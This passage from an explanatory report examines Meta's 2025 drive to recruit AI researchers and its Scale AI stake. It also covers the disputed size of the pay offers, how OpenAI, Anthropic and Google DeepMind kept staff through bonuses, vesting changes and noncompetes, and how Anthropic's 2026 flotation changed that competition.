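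Because Meta held 49 per cent of Scale and no votes, Scale could also still present itself as independent. This mattered because Scale sold data to Meta's competitors, which would have had little reason to stay with a supplier that Meta owned outright. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive and promised customers that the work would continue. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while running Meta's AI research, so customers had to trust that Scale would keep their information from him.

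That was a lot to ask, because Scale's contractors write, label and grade the examples that models learn from. Anyone who sees a lab's orders can work out which skills it is trying to teach its next model and roughly where its current model is weak.

### What the deal did to Scale

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. Within days of the announcement, it was talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work, according to a Reuters report summarised in heise online's *After Meta entry*. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back.

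OpenAI's case is less clear. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale and that labs should not "ice the ecosystem" whenever someone made an acquisition. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) also quotes the spokesperson's explanation that the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Forbes had reported the wind-down too. Scale was probably losing OpenAI's business anyway, and the deal made it easier for OpenAI to say so publicly.

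In July 2025 Scale cut 14 per cent of its staff and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a note to staff described by OODA Loop, Droege mostly blamed overhiring and bureaucracy but also mentioned "shifts in market demand". Scale still had a record year in 2025, with revenue of just under $1 billion, but that was less than half of what it had expected before the deal. Droege moved the company towards building AI applications for large businesses and government. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment of a new chief executive in July 2026 as part of that change.

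Scale has continued to retreat from the labs. In December 2026 it laid off dozens of people from the team that prepares data for frontier labs (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team works with, so one or both may have kept some business with Scale or come back.

The purchase made Scale less valuable, because part of its value was that every leading lab used it, and the other labs had a reason to leave once Meta owned half. Zuckerberg presumably foresaw this, and the price makes sense only if he thought Wang and the recruits Wang could bring were worth several billion dollars. The deal did little to hold back competitors, since newer suppliers such as Mercor were ready to take the work.

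### The companies that would not sell

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had approached Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity as well as Wang's company, and that both had rebuffed it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to work only on superintelligence, without selling products along the way. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Perplexity makes an AI search engine. One CNBC source said both sides had dropped the Perplexity talks, while another said Perplexity had walked away.

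When Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, who had run the company since its founding. Meta also hired Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, who invested in start-ups with Gross. Friedman was a natural ally for Wang, since he had long been an investor in Scale, and he had spent the previous year on an advisory group at Meta (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*).

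Fortune reported that Meta had also put billions into the pair's venture fund, and ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* describes Meta as making a 49 per cent purchase for the second time. Li's figures do not support "billions" for the quarter. If the whole $14.3 billion for Scale fell in that quarter, only about $0.8 billion remained for all other investments of the same kind. Meta may have paid later, or paid less. The fund had backed both Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, so a stake in it would have given Meta a small indirect interest in two companies that had turned it down.

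Thinking Machines Lab was the third target. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it early in 2025 with several colleagues from OpenAI, and it raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 August that Zuckerberg had asked Murati about buying the company and she had said no. Meta then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees one by one. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that Meta was interested in buying the company.

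### How the individual offers worked

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. In early June, *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) described reports that he was meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto to fill a team of about 50. He worked from what *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) calls a "literal list" of names. According to The Wall Street Journal, he contacted researchers by email and WhatsApp, and some did not believe the messages came from him. He compared notes on candidates with two other Meta executives in a chat called "Recruiting Party".

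A personal message from Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, signaled to a researcher that the project had his full attention, and the time this took him made the signal more believable. His involvement also let Meta settle unusual terms quickly, without the pay bands and committees that would normally limit an offer.

Some offers came with short deadlines, according to messages to OpenAI staff that Wired published at the end of June. In them, a research leader told staff to resist pressure and "exploding offers", which expire within days. A short deadline mainly hurts the current employer, which has less time to prepare a counteroffer. It also keeps the researcher from collecting rival bids or waiting to see whether colleagues are going too. The messages do not show how many of Meta's offers had such a deadline, and OpenAI's managers had a strong incentive to make the offers sound unpleasant.

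The pay had three main parts. Bloomberg reported that the package for Ruoming Pang, a recruit from Apple, included a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. Salaries were the smallest part. Lutz puts the highest base salary Meta paid a research engineer at $440,000, while a package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year.

Shares normally vest over four years, a quarter each year. The offers reported in the press gave much more in the first year. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million, with more than $100 million, or at least a third, in the first year. The New York Times reported one of about $250 million, with up to $100 million, or up to about 40 per cent, in the first year. Lutz adds that shares often vested immediately.

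Early vesting helped offset the unvested shares that researchers would lose by leaving a start-up such as OpenAI or Anthropic. For example, a researcher might give up $40 million in shares that would have vested over the next two years. An offer of $100 million spread evenly over four years would bring in $50 million over those two years, which is only $10 million more than staying in the period the researcher can predict best. If $60 million of the offer vested in the first year, it would more than cover the loss within a year. Recruits from start-ups could also get larger signing bonuses to make up for what they gave up.

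Meta's shares also had the advantage of trading every day on a public market, whereas people who held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. A researcher who doubted that the AI boom would last might reasonably have preferred $50 million in Meta shares to $80 million in shares of a private lab. The drawback for Meta was that someone who had collected 40 per cent of the money after a year had less reason to stay for the rest.

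### The promise of compute

Zuckerberg insisted that people were not joining only for the money. In July 2025 he was already making his claim about compute per researcher to The Information. He said that candidates for other parts of Meta had usually asked how large their teams would be, while these candidates wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible. On the July results call he offered "unparalleled compute" and named two data centres, Prometheus, which would need at least a gigawatt of electricity, and Hyperion, which could grow to five gigawatts.

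Much of the computing power Meta offered did not exist yet. Prometheus was due in 2026 and Hyperion would take several years, so recruits had to believe that Zuckerberg would keep spending. Meta had spent more than $60 billion on the metaverse with little to show for it, which a recruit could take as a sign that he was persistent or that he sometimes stayed with failing projects too long.

He also told The Information that the pay was "quite small" next to the cost of the data centres. Meta planned to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Fifty researchers at an average of $50 million a year would cost $2.5 billion, or under 4 per cent of that, and would cover their own cost if they made the chips even 4 per cent more productive. This comparison leaves out the effect on everyone else's pay. Li told investors on the same call that employee compensation would be the second-largest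 cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

### The disputed figures

The New York Times, as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, first reported the sums on 10 June 2025. Meta had offered dozens of researchers packages of seven to nine figures, or anywhere from $1 million to $999 million. The best-known number came a week later from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast, that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff, with signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in pay per year.

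Bosworth responded at a company meeting, in remarks that leaked to The Verge. He accused Altman of dishonesty for implying that Meta was making such offers to everyone. He said that only a few people in senior roles could get very large sums, which combined several kinds of pay and were not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote publicly that the three had not received $100 million to sign and called the story "fake news".

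These denials are narrower than they sound. Beyer spoke only for three people, and Bosworth did not deny that Meta had offered someone $100 million in total.

| Who, how much and over what period | First reported by | What Meta or the recipient said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of researchers: seven to nine figures, no period given | The New York Times, June 2025 | No names or amounts confirmed | Some had already agreed to join |
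| OpenAI staff: $100 million signing bonuses, and more than that a year | Sam Altman on *Uncapped*, June 2025 | Bosworth: large sums for a few leaders only, and not as signing bonuses. Beyer: "fake news" | Several joined. Nobody has confirmed a signing bonus of this size |
| Top researchers: up to $300 million over four years, over $100 million of it in the first | Wired, July 2025 | Meta: press accounts misrepresent the size and structure of the offers | Wired named no recipient |
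| Ruoming Pang, Apple: more than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg, July 2025 | Amount unconfirmed | Joined in July 2025 |
| Matt Deitke, Vercept: about $125 million, then about $250 million, over four years | The New York Times, July 2025 | Amount unconfirmed | Refused the lower offer and accepted the higher |
| Thinking Machines staff: $200 million to $500 million over four years, and one offer above $1 billion | Wired, July 2025 | Meta: a handful of offers, one of them sizeable, and the details are wrong | Nobody had accepted when Wired reported it |
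| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines: up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal, August 2025 | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused, then joined Meta in October 2025 |

Every figure in the table except Altman's comes from unnamed sources, and Altman was describing a competitor's offers to his own staff. Where Meta responded, it disputed the details but never published correct ones. The hires are much better established than the amounts offered.

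### Why a package, a year's pay and a signing bonus get mixed up

A hypothetical offer of $200 million over four years might include a $20 million signing bonus, a salary of $1 million a year and $176 million in shares, of which $70 million vest in the first year. One journalist could accurately report a $200 million package, another first-year pay of $91 million, and a third a $20 million signing bonus. Someone repeating the first-year figure in conversation could easily turn it into "a signing bonus of about $100 million".

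That may be what happened to Altman's figure, which is quite close to Wired's account of more than $100 million in the first year, with shares vesting immediately. For an OpenAI manager trying to match the offer, shares that vest at once are nearly the same as cash on signing, but they are different for Meta because the recruit has to start work and the company pays in shares.

The total also depends on Meta's future share price. If the shares rise by half after the first year, the $106 million of shares still to vest become worth $159 million, and the offer pays $253 million in total. If the recruit leaves after a year, it pays $91 million. The Wall Street Journal described Tulloch's $1.5 billion as what the package could be worth with top bonuses and extraordinary share performance, and Stone objected that any such value depended on the shares going up. The guaranteed part may have been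 a fraction of the $1.5 billion.

People who talk to reporters about the offers have reasons to prefer higher or lower figures. Altman gained if his departing staff looked greedy and those who stayed looked loyal. Meta gained from playing the sums down, because thousands of its other engineers might ask why they were earning so much less. Researchers who have refused an offer, or are still negotiating one, have no reason to mention its conditions. Reporters also tend to drop the words "up to" when they repeat a figure from an earlier article.

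### Who joined

The best list of recruits is in Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025, which names 11 people besides Wang and Friedman. Sorted by the employer they left, as Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, sorted them, they were:

- **OpenAI (seven):** Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao.
- **Google DeepMind (two):** Jack Rae and Pei Sun.
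- **Anthropic (one):** Joel Pobar, who had previously spent 11 years at Meta.
- **Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants (one):** Johan Schalkwyk, who had earlier held one of Google's most senior engineering ranks.

Nobody on the list came from Apple. Pang, who had led the team behind Apple's own language models, joined the following week, and Bloomberg reported that several of his former colleagues followed over the summer. The memo also omits Gross and the three researchers from Zurich. Zuckerberg wrote that more people would join in the coming weeks.

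According to the descriptions beside their names, eight of the 11 hires had worked on reasoning models, six of them on OpenAI's o-series and two on Google's Gemini. Bansal had pioneered the use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on a model's chains of reasoning. Reasoning was one of the two things that Bosworth says Meta missed by putting everyone on Llama 3, and Zuckerberg was hiring people to rebuild the work that Meta had let lapse.

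Those six had also worked on overlapping projects in the same lab, so Meta was hiring a group of colleagues, an approach supported by the studies of star analysts. Zhao, whom Zuckerberg credited as a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, became the new lab's chief scientist in July. Zuckerberg's credits may overstate individual contributions, since large teams built all of these models and he was writing to impress his own staff.

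### Who refused, and why

On *Uncapped*, Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within two weeks Bloomberg had reported four departures to Meta, and Fortune (2025) called Altman "at least partially" incorrect. By the end of the month, at least seven people had left for Meta. Altman could still argue that the very best had stayed, but nobody can check that claim.

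Noam Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, turned Meta down, according to The Wall Street Journal. Wired reported that a senior OpenAI researcher also declined Meta's offer of the chief scientist job before it went to Zhao.

Altman's explanation was that his staff thought OpenAI had the better chance of reaching superintelligence and would eventually be the more valuable company. This is self-serving but plausible, because a researcher who expects OpenAI to win has reason to value its shares above Meta's and to want to be there when it does. That reason to stay weakens whenever respected colleagues leave.

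When Sutskever took over from Gross as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, he said the company was flattered by the attention but wanted to see its work through, and that it had the compute and people it needed. Meta's main attractions were money and chips, so someone who already had enough of both to do the work had little to gain by moving.

Wired's sources at Thinking Machines had other objections. Some had doubts about Wang, who had run a data company and had never led the training of a frontier model. Others disliked what Meta would do with the models, because they expected their work to end up filling Facebook and Instagram with AI-generated videos. A larger offer would not directly address either objection.

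Founders and early employees also had a financial reason to stay. The holdings of Murati's colleagues are not public, but as an illustration, a 3 per cent share of a company worth $12 billion would be worth $360 million on paper. If the company grew to around $300 billion, the size OpenAI had already reached in 2025, that share would be worth $9 billion before new investors reduced it. Such growth is unlikely, but someone who believes in the company could turn down several hundred million dollars and still care about money.

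Refusing could also be a way of negotiating. Matt Deitke, then 24, had left a doctoral programme and co-founded Vercept, a small start-up building AI agents. He turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted after Zuckerberg met him and roughly doubled the offer. No rival lab is known to have bid anything close to that. In the simple auction described earlier, the second-highest bid sets the price, so Deitke would have received much less. He did better because he could credibly stay at Vercept, and because he could tell from the size of the first offer how much Meta wanted him.

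A refusal was not always final. Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had earlier spent more than a decade at Meta, returned there in October 2025, two months after the story of the $1.5 billion offer. Thinking Machines said he left for personal reasons, and the terms he accepted are not public. Another of its founders, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and moved to Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

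## How rival labs kept their staff

OpenAI lost more researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025 than any other lab, and its response is the best documented because its internal messages leaked. By Saturday 28 June four researchers had left, including the three from Zurich, and news of four more departures broke that weekend. *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that Saturday that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

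Chen wrote that he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or reviewing pay. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* quotes him as saying he would fight to keep people, but not "at the price of fairness to others". Seven other leaders added notes, several urging staff to tell a manager if Meta approached them, which would give OpenAI a chance to make a counteroffer. OpenAI had closed most of its operations for a week so that staff, some of whom had reportedly been working 80 hours a week, could rest. One leader warned that Meta would use the break to rush people into deciding alone.

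Bosworth told Meta's staff that Altman was countering Meta's offers, The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI had also made counteroffers before Meta's campaign. Reuters reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had offered some researchers considering joining Safe Superintelligence a $2 million bonus and at least $20 million in extra shares, and that some had to stay only a year to keep the full bonus. A lab can also counter with a bigger job. Putting someone in charge of a project costs no cash and gives colleagues no figure to compare with their own pay, although the project's compute has to be taken from another team.

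Accounts differ on how well this worked. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the four latest departures a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, and said he was disappointed that the leadership had not kept them. *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Altman told staff Meta had hired a few great people but had missed its top choices and gone "quite far down their list". In December, Chen said on a podcast that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and had $10 billion to spend on talent (Fortune, 2025). The figure is weak evidence because he was describing a competitor's budget, but it would cover fifty packages of $200 million, and Zuckerberg reportedly wanted a team of fifty.

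### Bonuses, vesting and share sales at OpenAI

In August 2025, just before GPT-5's launch, Altman announced a special bonus for about 1,000 people, a third of OpenAI's staff. NDTV, citing The Verge, reported that it went to researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Top researchers would get several million dollars each, and engineers would average hundreds of thousands. According to TechBriefly (2025), recipients could take the money in cash, shares or both, paid quarterly over two years. OpenAI did not publish the total, but it would be $770 million if 100 researchers got $5 million each and 900 engineers got $300,000 each.

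Paying the bonus in instalments discourages people from leaving, because they lose any payments still due. Someone with a $4 million bonus who left after three of the eight payments would lose $2.5 million. Meta could easily cover that for a researcher it valued at $100 million, so the scheme protected better against ordinary offers to many people than against Meta's biggest offers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025, puts OpenAI's largest retention bonus at $1.5 million, well below The Verge's figure for top researchers, though it may describe a different scheme.

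OpenAI also changed its vesting rules. Most start-ups have a one-year "cliff", so new employees who leave before then get no shares. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. Someone with a $4 million grant over four years who left after 11 months would lose about $917,000 under the standard rule but keep it under the new one.

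*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it ended the restriction so new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. The change makes OpenAI more attractive to join but also easier to leave, so it helps with recruiting more than retention. OpenAI had also first loosened the restriction two months before Meta's offers became public.

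A third way to keep staff was to let them sell shares, as Meta's recruits could do on any trading day. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation, up from $300 billion that spring. By February 2026 the reported valuation was $830 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $10 million in the spring would have been worth nearly $28 million, before dilution from new shares.

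OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million each for its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The total equalled 46.2 per cent of revenue. Stock-based pay averaged about 6 per cent of revenue at 18 large technology companies before they went public, and was 14.6 per cent at Google, one of the higher ones, according to an analysis reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. A few very large grants can raise OpenAI's average well above what a typical employee receives.

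OpenAI's share-based pay was already rising before Meta's 2025 hiring spree. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, it grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, which was more than the company's revenue that year. The $6 billion for 2025 was only 36 per cent higher, and OpenAI had more staff to share it. Meta's bidding probably made the increase larger, but the yearly totals aren't enough to tell by how much.

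### Why Anthropic refused to match offers

Suppose a rival offers one researcher $150 million and the employer matches it. If 1,000 colleagues then ask why they earn so much less, and the employer gives each of them a $1 million raise, the match costs $1.15 billion, about 87 per cent of which goes to people who had no offer. An employer that values the researcher at $200 million would gain $50 million from matching if nobody else's pay changed. If it also has to give 1,000 colleagues raises, it gains only if those raises average less than $50,000.

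Whether matching costs this much depends on why the colleagues get raises. If they never learn of the match, or agree that the researcher is exceptional, the cost stays close to $150 million. If other labs are about to bid for the colleagues too, the employer will have to pay them more anyway, so those raises aren't a cost of matching. OpenAI's August bonus went to about as many people as in the example, and each perhaps got slightly less. Staff also learn from matching that the way to get a raise is to find an outside offer, and some of those who look for one will leave.

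Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast at the end of July 2025 that he had told the whole company it would not respond to Meta's offers one by one. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and does not negotiate within it. Amodei argued that it would be unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had thrown a dart and hit their name. He added that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other companies had, despite Meta's attempts to recruit its staff.

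The argument is strong if Meta chose people almost at random, but weak if it was good at finding the best ones. A lab that pays everyone at a level the same will underpay a researcher who is worth far more than the others, and a rival that knows the lab won't match offers needs to bid only slightly above the lab's published pay scale. It is also unclear how hard Meta tried to recruit from Anthropic. In late June, The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was reportedly not a major target for Meta's recruiters, which contradicts Amodei's account and would partly explain why Anthropic lost so few people.

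Anthropic kept the policy as it grew. In August 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that candidates still could not negotiate. They also had an interview about values, where one candidate had to say how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Two former employees said this question was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that some candidates had heard it in 2025. The question is a poor filter because candidates can guess the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

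Anthropic refuses to negotiate, but it still pays its staff a lot. By November 2026 they were costing it more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That figure probably includes shares.

Apple also declined to match Meta and lost Pang and several of his colleagues. The package Bloomberg reported for Pang was larger than the pay of anyone at Apple except Tim Cook, the chief executive, so matching it would have upset the company's whole pay scale.

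### Google DeepMind's noncompetes and share awards

Because Google DeepMind is based in London, it can use noncompetes to keep staff, which its American competitors cannot. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Some people working on Gemini had to wait six months, and senior researchers could face the full year. Google said it used noncompetes selectively, to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their noncompetes, and advised people not to sign them.

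Paying a researcher $2 million to stay at home for a year costs far less than a $150 million counteroffer. It also makes the researcher less valuable to a rival. Suppose a rival would pay $200 million, $80 million of it for knowledge of unpublished experiments. If half of that knowledge goes out of date during the year, the rival's limit falls to $160 million, so it can barely outbid a current employer willing to pay $150 million. But the researcher loses a year in a fast-moving field, so people choosing their first employer have a reason to avoid labs that impose such terms.

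English courts enforce a noncompete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information. California has done the opposite since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a firm. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for terms limited in scope. Since 2024 California has also treated noncompetes signed elsewhere as void, though an English court could still enforce one against somebody living in England. Most of the researchers Meta wanted worked in California, so their employers could not delay them with noncompetes. The labs also could not agree to leave each other's staff alone, because American antitrust law forbids no-poach agreements.

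DeepMind raised pay as well. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had offered top researchers packages of $20 million a year, given AI researchers extra share awards outside the usual annual round, and shortened vesting on some awards from four years to three. On the shorter schedule, a $12 million award would pay $4 million a year instead of $3 million, but the researcher could also leave a year earlier without forfeiting any of it.

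These measures did not keep two of Google's best-known researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported both departures in the same week. Google had rehired Shazeer less than two years earlier through a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, with his start-up, Character.AI. The deal also brought Google other staff and a licence, but press accounts at the time described Shazeer's return as the main reason for it.

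### Who stayed and where people went

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm with a career database built largely from public profiles. For its May 2025 report, the firm counted how many employees hired at least two years earlier had stayed through their second year. The yearly losses in the table are calculated from these figures and assume that people left at the same rate in both years.

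| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | 78 per cent | 12 per cent |
| OpenAI | 67 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Meta | 64 per cent | 20 per cent |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

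If these ratios count moves, company size explains part of them. For example, if OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 2 per cent of each group moved to the other company, forty people would go one way and ten the other, a ratio of four to one, although neither group was keener to leave. The retention figures may also mix layoffs with resignations, because career profiles rarely show why somebody left, and Meta announced about 21,000 layoffs between November 2022 and March 2023. Anthropic had hired few people by spring 2023, so a few departures would change its score. The figures also cover all staff, not just the few researchers who received Meta's largest offers, and they stop before those offers began.

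A quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind now join Anthropic, according to The Business Index's newsletter *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), which names Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, among them. Its data do not support its opening claim that half of DeepMind's talent is leaving for Anthropic. If DeepMind still loses about 12 per cent of its staff a year, the quarter who join Anthropic would be about 3 per cent of its staff.

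Many senior people joined Anthropic in 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, two more of the scientists behind AlphaFold, a co-founder of xAI, and Microsoft's head of AI platforms. It concludes that Anthropic had quietly assembled the dream team that Meta spent heavily to get. Such lists leave out people who left Anthropic, but the flow figures point in the same direction.

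### Mission, pay or share value

Rising share value does not seem to have been the main reason people stayed, since the labs whose value grew fastest did not always keep the most staff. Between early 2023 and spring 2025, Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold and OpenAI's about tenfold. Meta's share price more than quadrupled, while the price of Alphabet shares, which DeepMind's staff receive, did not quite double. Yet DeepMind kept 78 per cent of its staff and OpenAI only 67 per cent. DeepMind's noncompetes may explain some of the difference, and OpenAI had been through an unusually turbulent period, including Altman's dismissal and return within five days in November 2023.

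Pay does not explain the ranking either, since Anthropic did not bid for individuals and still kept the most people. Mission may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, and The Decoder noted that some of OpenAI's safety researchers followed them because of Altman's push to sell products quickly. People who chose a small, safety-minded lab in 2022 or 2023 were already less interested in money than most, so Anthropic's early retention is weak evidence of how well it would keep the thousands who joined later.

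Mills reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, and according to 凤凰网 he warned internally that more and more of them had come for the money. In a blog post of 30 November 2026, he again argued for the importance of mission, writing that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic and asking them to tell the companies they turned down. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports his claim that rivals often adopt the practice after hearing this several times. The recruits know what their new chief executive would like to hear, so their stated reasons are not strong evidence of why they came.

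By 2026, outsiders could not tell which of these motives led researchers to choose Anthropic, because it had the mission, some of the strongest models and the fastest-rising shares.

### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. In spring 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, and passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a value of $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, although the share price had risen to $97.17 by then. That figure probably leaves out options and other shares that Anthropic had promised but not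 yet issued.

The roughly 24-fold rise in Anthropic's value between March 2025 and its flotation did more to keep staff than a counteroffer could have. A grant of $8 million in shares over four years, made that March, would be worth $96 million even if new shares had diluted its value by half. After 20 months, $56 million of it would still be unvested, or $24 million for each remaining year, which is nearly the yearly average of a $100 million package from Meta. Anthropic could refuse to match offers partly because investors had, in effect, matched them by raising the value of its shares. Amodei could not have counted on that in July 2025, when the company was worth far less.

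The filing lists about 1.8 billion staff options, which let employees buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these are worth about $235 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives a similar total of $232 billion, an average of $44 million across 5,300 employees. The median holding is much smaller, at around $10 million, based on estimates Cameron cites that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. These estimates depend on models of when people were hired, and some of the holders have already left.

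In 2025 Meta's recruiters could say that its shares, unlike Anthropic's, were easy to sell for cash, but Meta no longer has that advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI's staff still depend on share sales that the company arranges because it is not yet public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that it will not go public until 2027.

Staff who can sell their shares can also afford to leave. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and a further 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. These limits don't stop anyone from resigning, because staff who leave keep their vested shares. On the morning of the flotation, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. Two weeks of trading is too short a time to tell whether they will happen. The shares stood at about $105 on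 30 November, so staff who had not sold were even richer.

New recruits' shares have less room to rise than those of the people who joined in 2025. For their shares to rise twelvefold, Anthropic would have to be worth $18 trillion, more than three times as much as Apple was that month. Anthropic will therefore have to rely more on pay and mission to keep them, and its retention over the next two years will be a better test of both than SignalFire's measurements.

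### How higher pay spread to other companies

Other companies also recruited from their rivals in 2025. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and promised recruits that xAI's shares had more room to grow.

Start-ups had to pay more for the same people. Tim Tully of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists could get $2 million to $4 million in shares at a company that had reached its fourth large funding round. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* draws on broader data from Carta, which manages share records for thousands of start-ups. Pay for engineers working on AI rose more than 30 per cent in a year, while the average start-up employee hired in 2025 got half as many shares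 as one hired in 2022. Walker doubted that most start-ups would copy OpenAI's vesting change, partly because their shares are much harder to sell.

Smaller labs were least able to afford to match Meta's offers. Matching a single $150 million offer in cash would have used 7.5 per cent of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines had just raised. Its founders turned Meta down in the summer of 2025, but four of them left in the year to July 2026. The fourth was Lilian Weng, who resigned on 27 July and said that the work had exhausted her. According to 凤凰网, news broke two days later that she was joining OpenAI to lead its research on AI systems that improve themselves.

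## What Meta got for its money

On 13 October 2026, a Meta model was third in a leading independent ranking. Five weeks later, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places, and Meta was well behind again. Meta does not publish what it paid individual recruits, but its accounts give a rough limit on their total cost.

### The cost in Meta's accounts

The table uses the annual results that Meta (2026) published in January 2026 and the half-year results it published in July. Figures are in billions of dollars.

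| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay | 16.7 | 20.4 | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| Research and development | 43.9 | 57.4 | 25.1 | 39.4 |
| Capital spending | 39.2 | 72.2 | 30.7 | 50.9 |
| Stakes bought in unlisted companies | 0.01 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
| Free cash flow | 52.1 | 43.6 | 18.9 | 13.2 |

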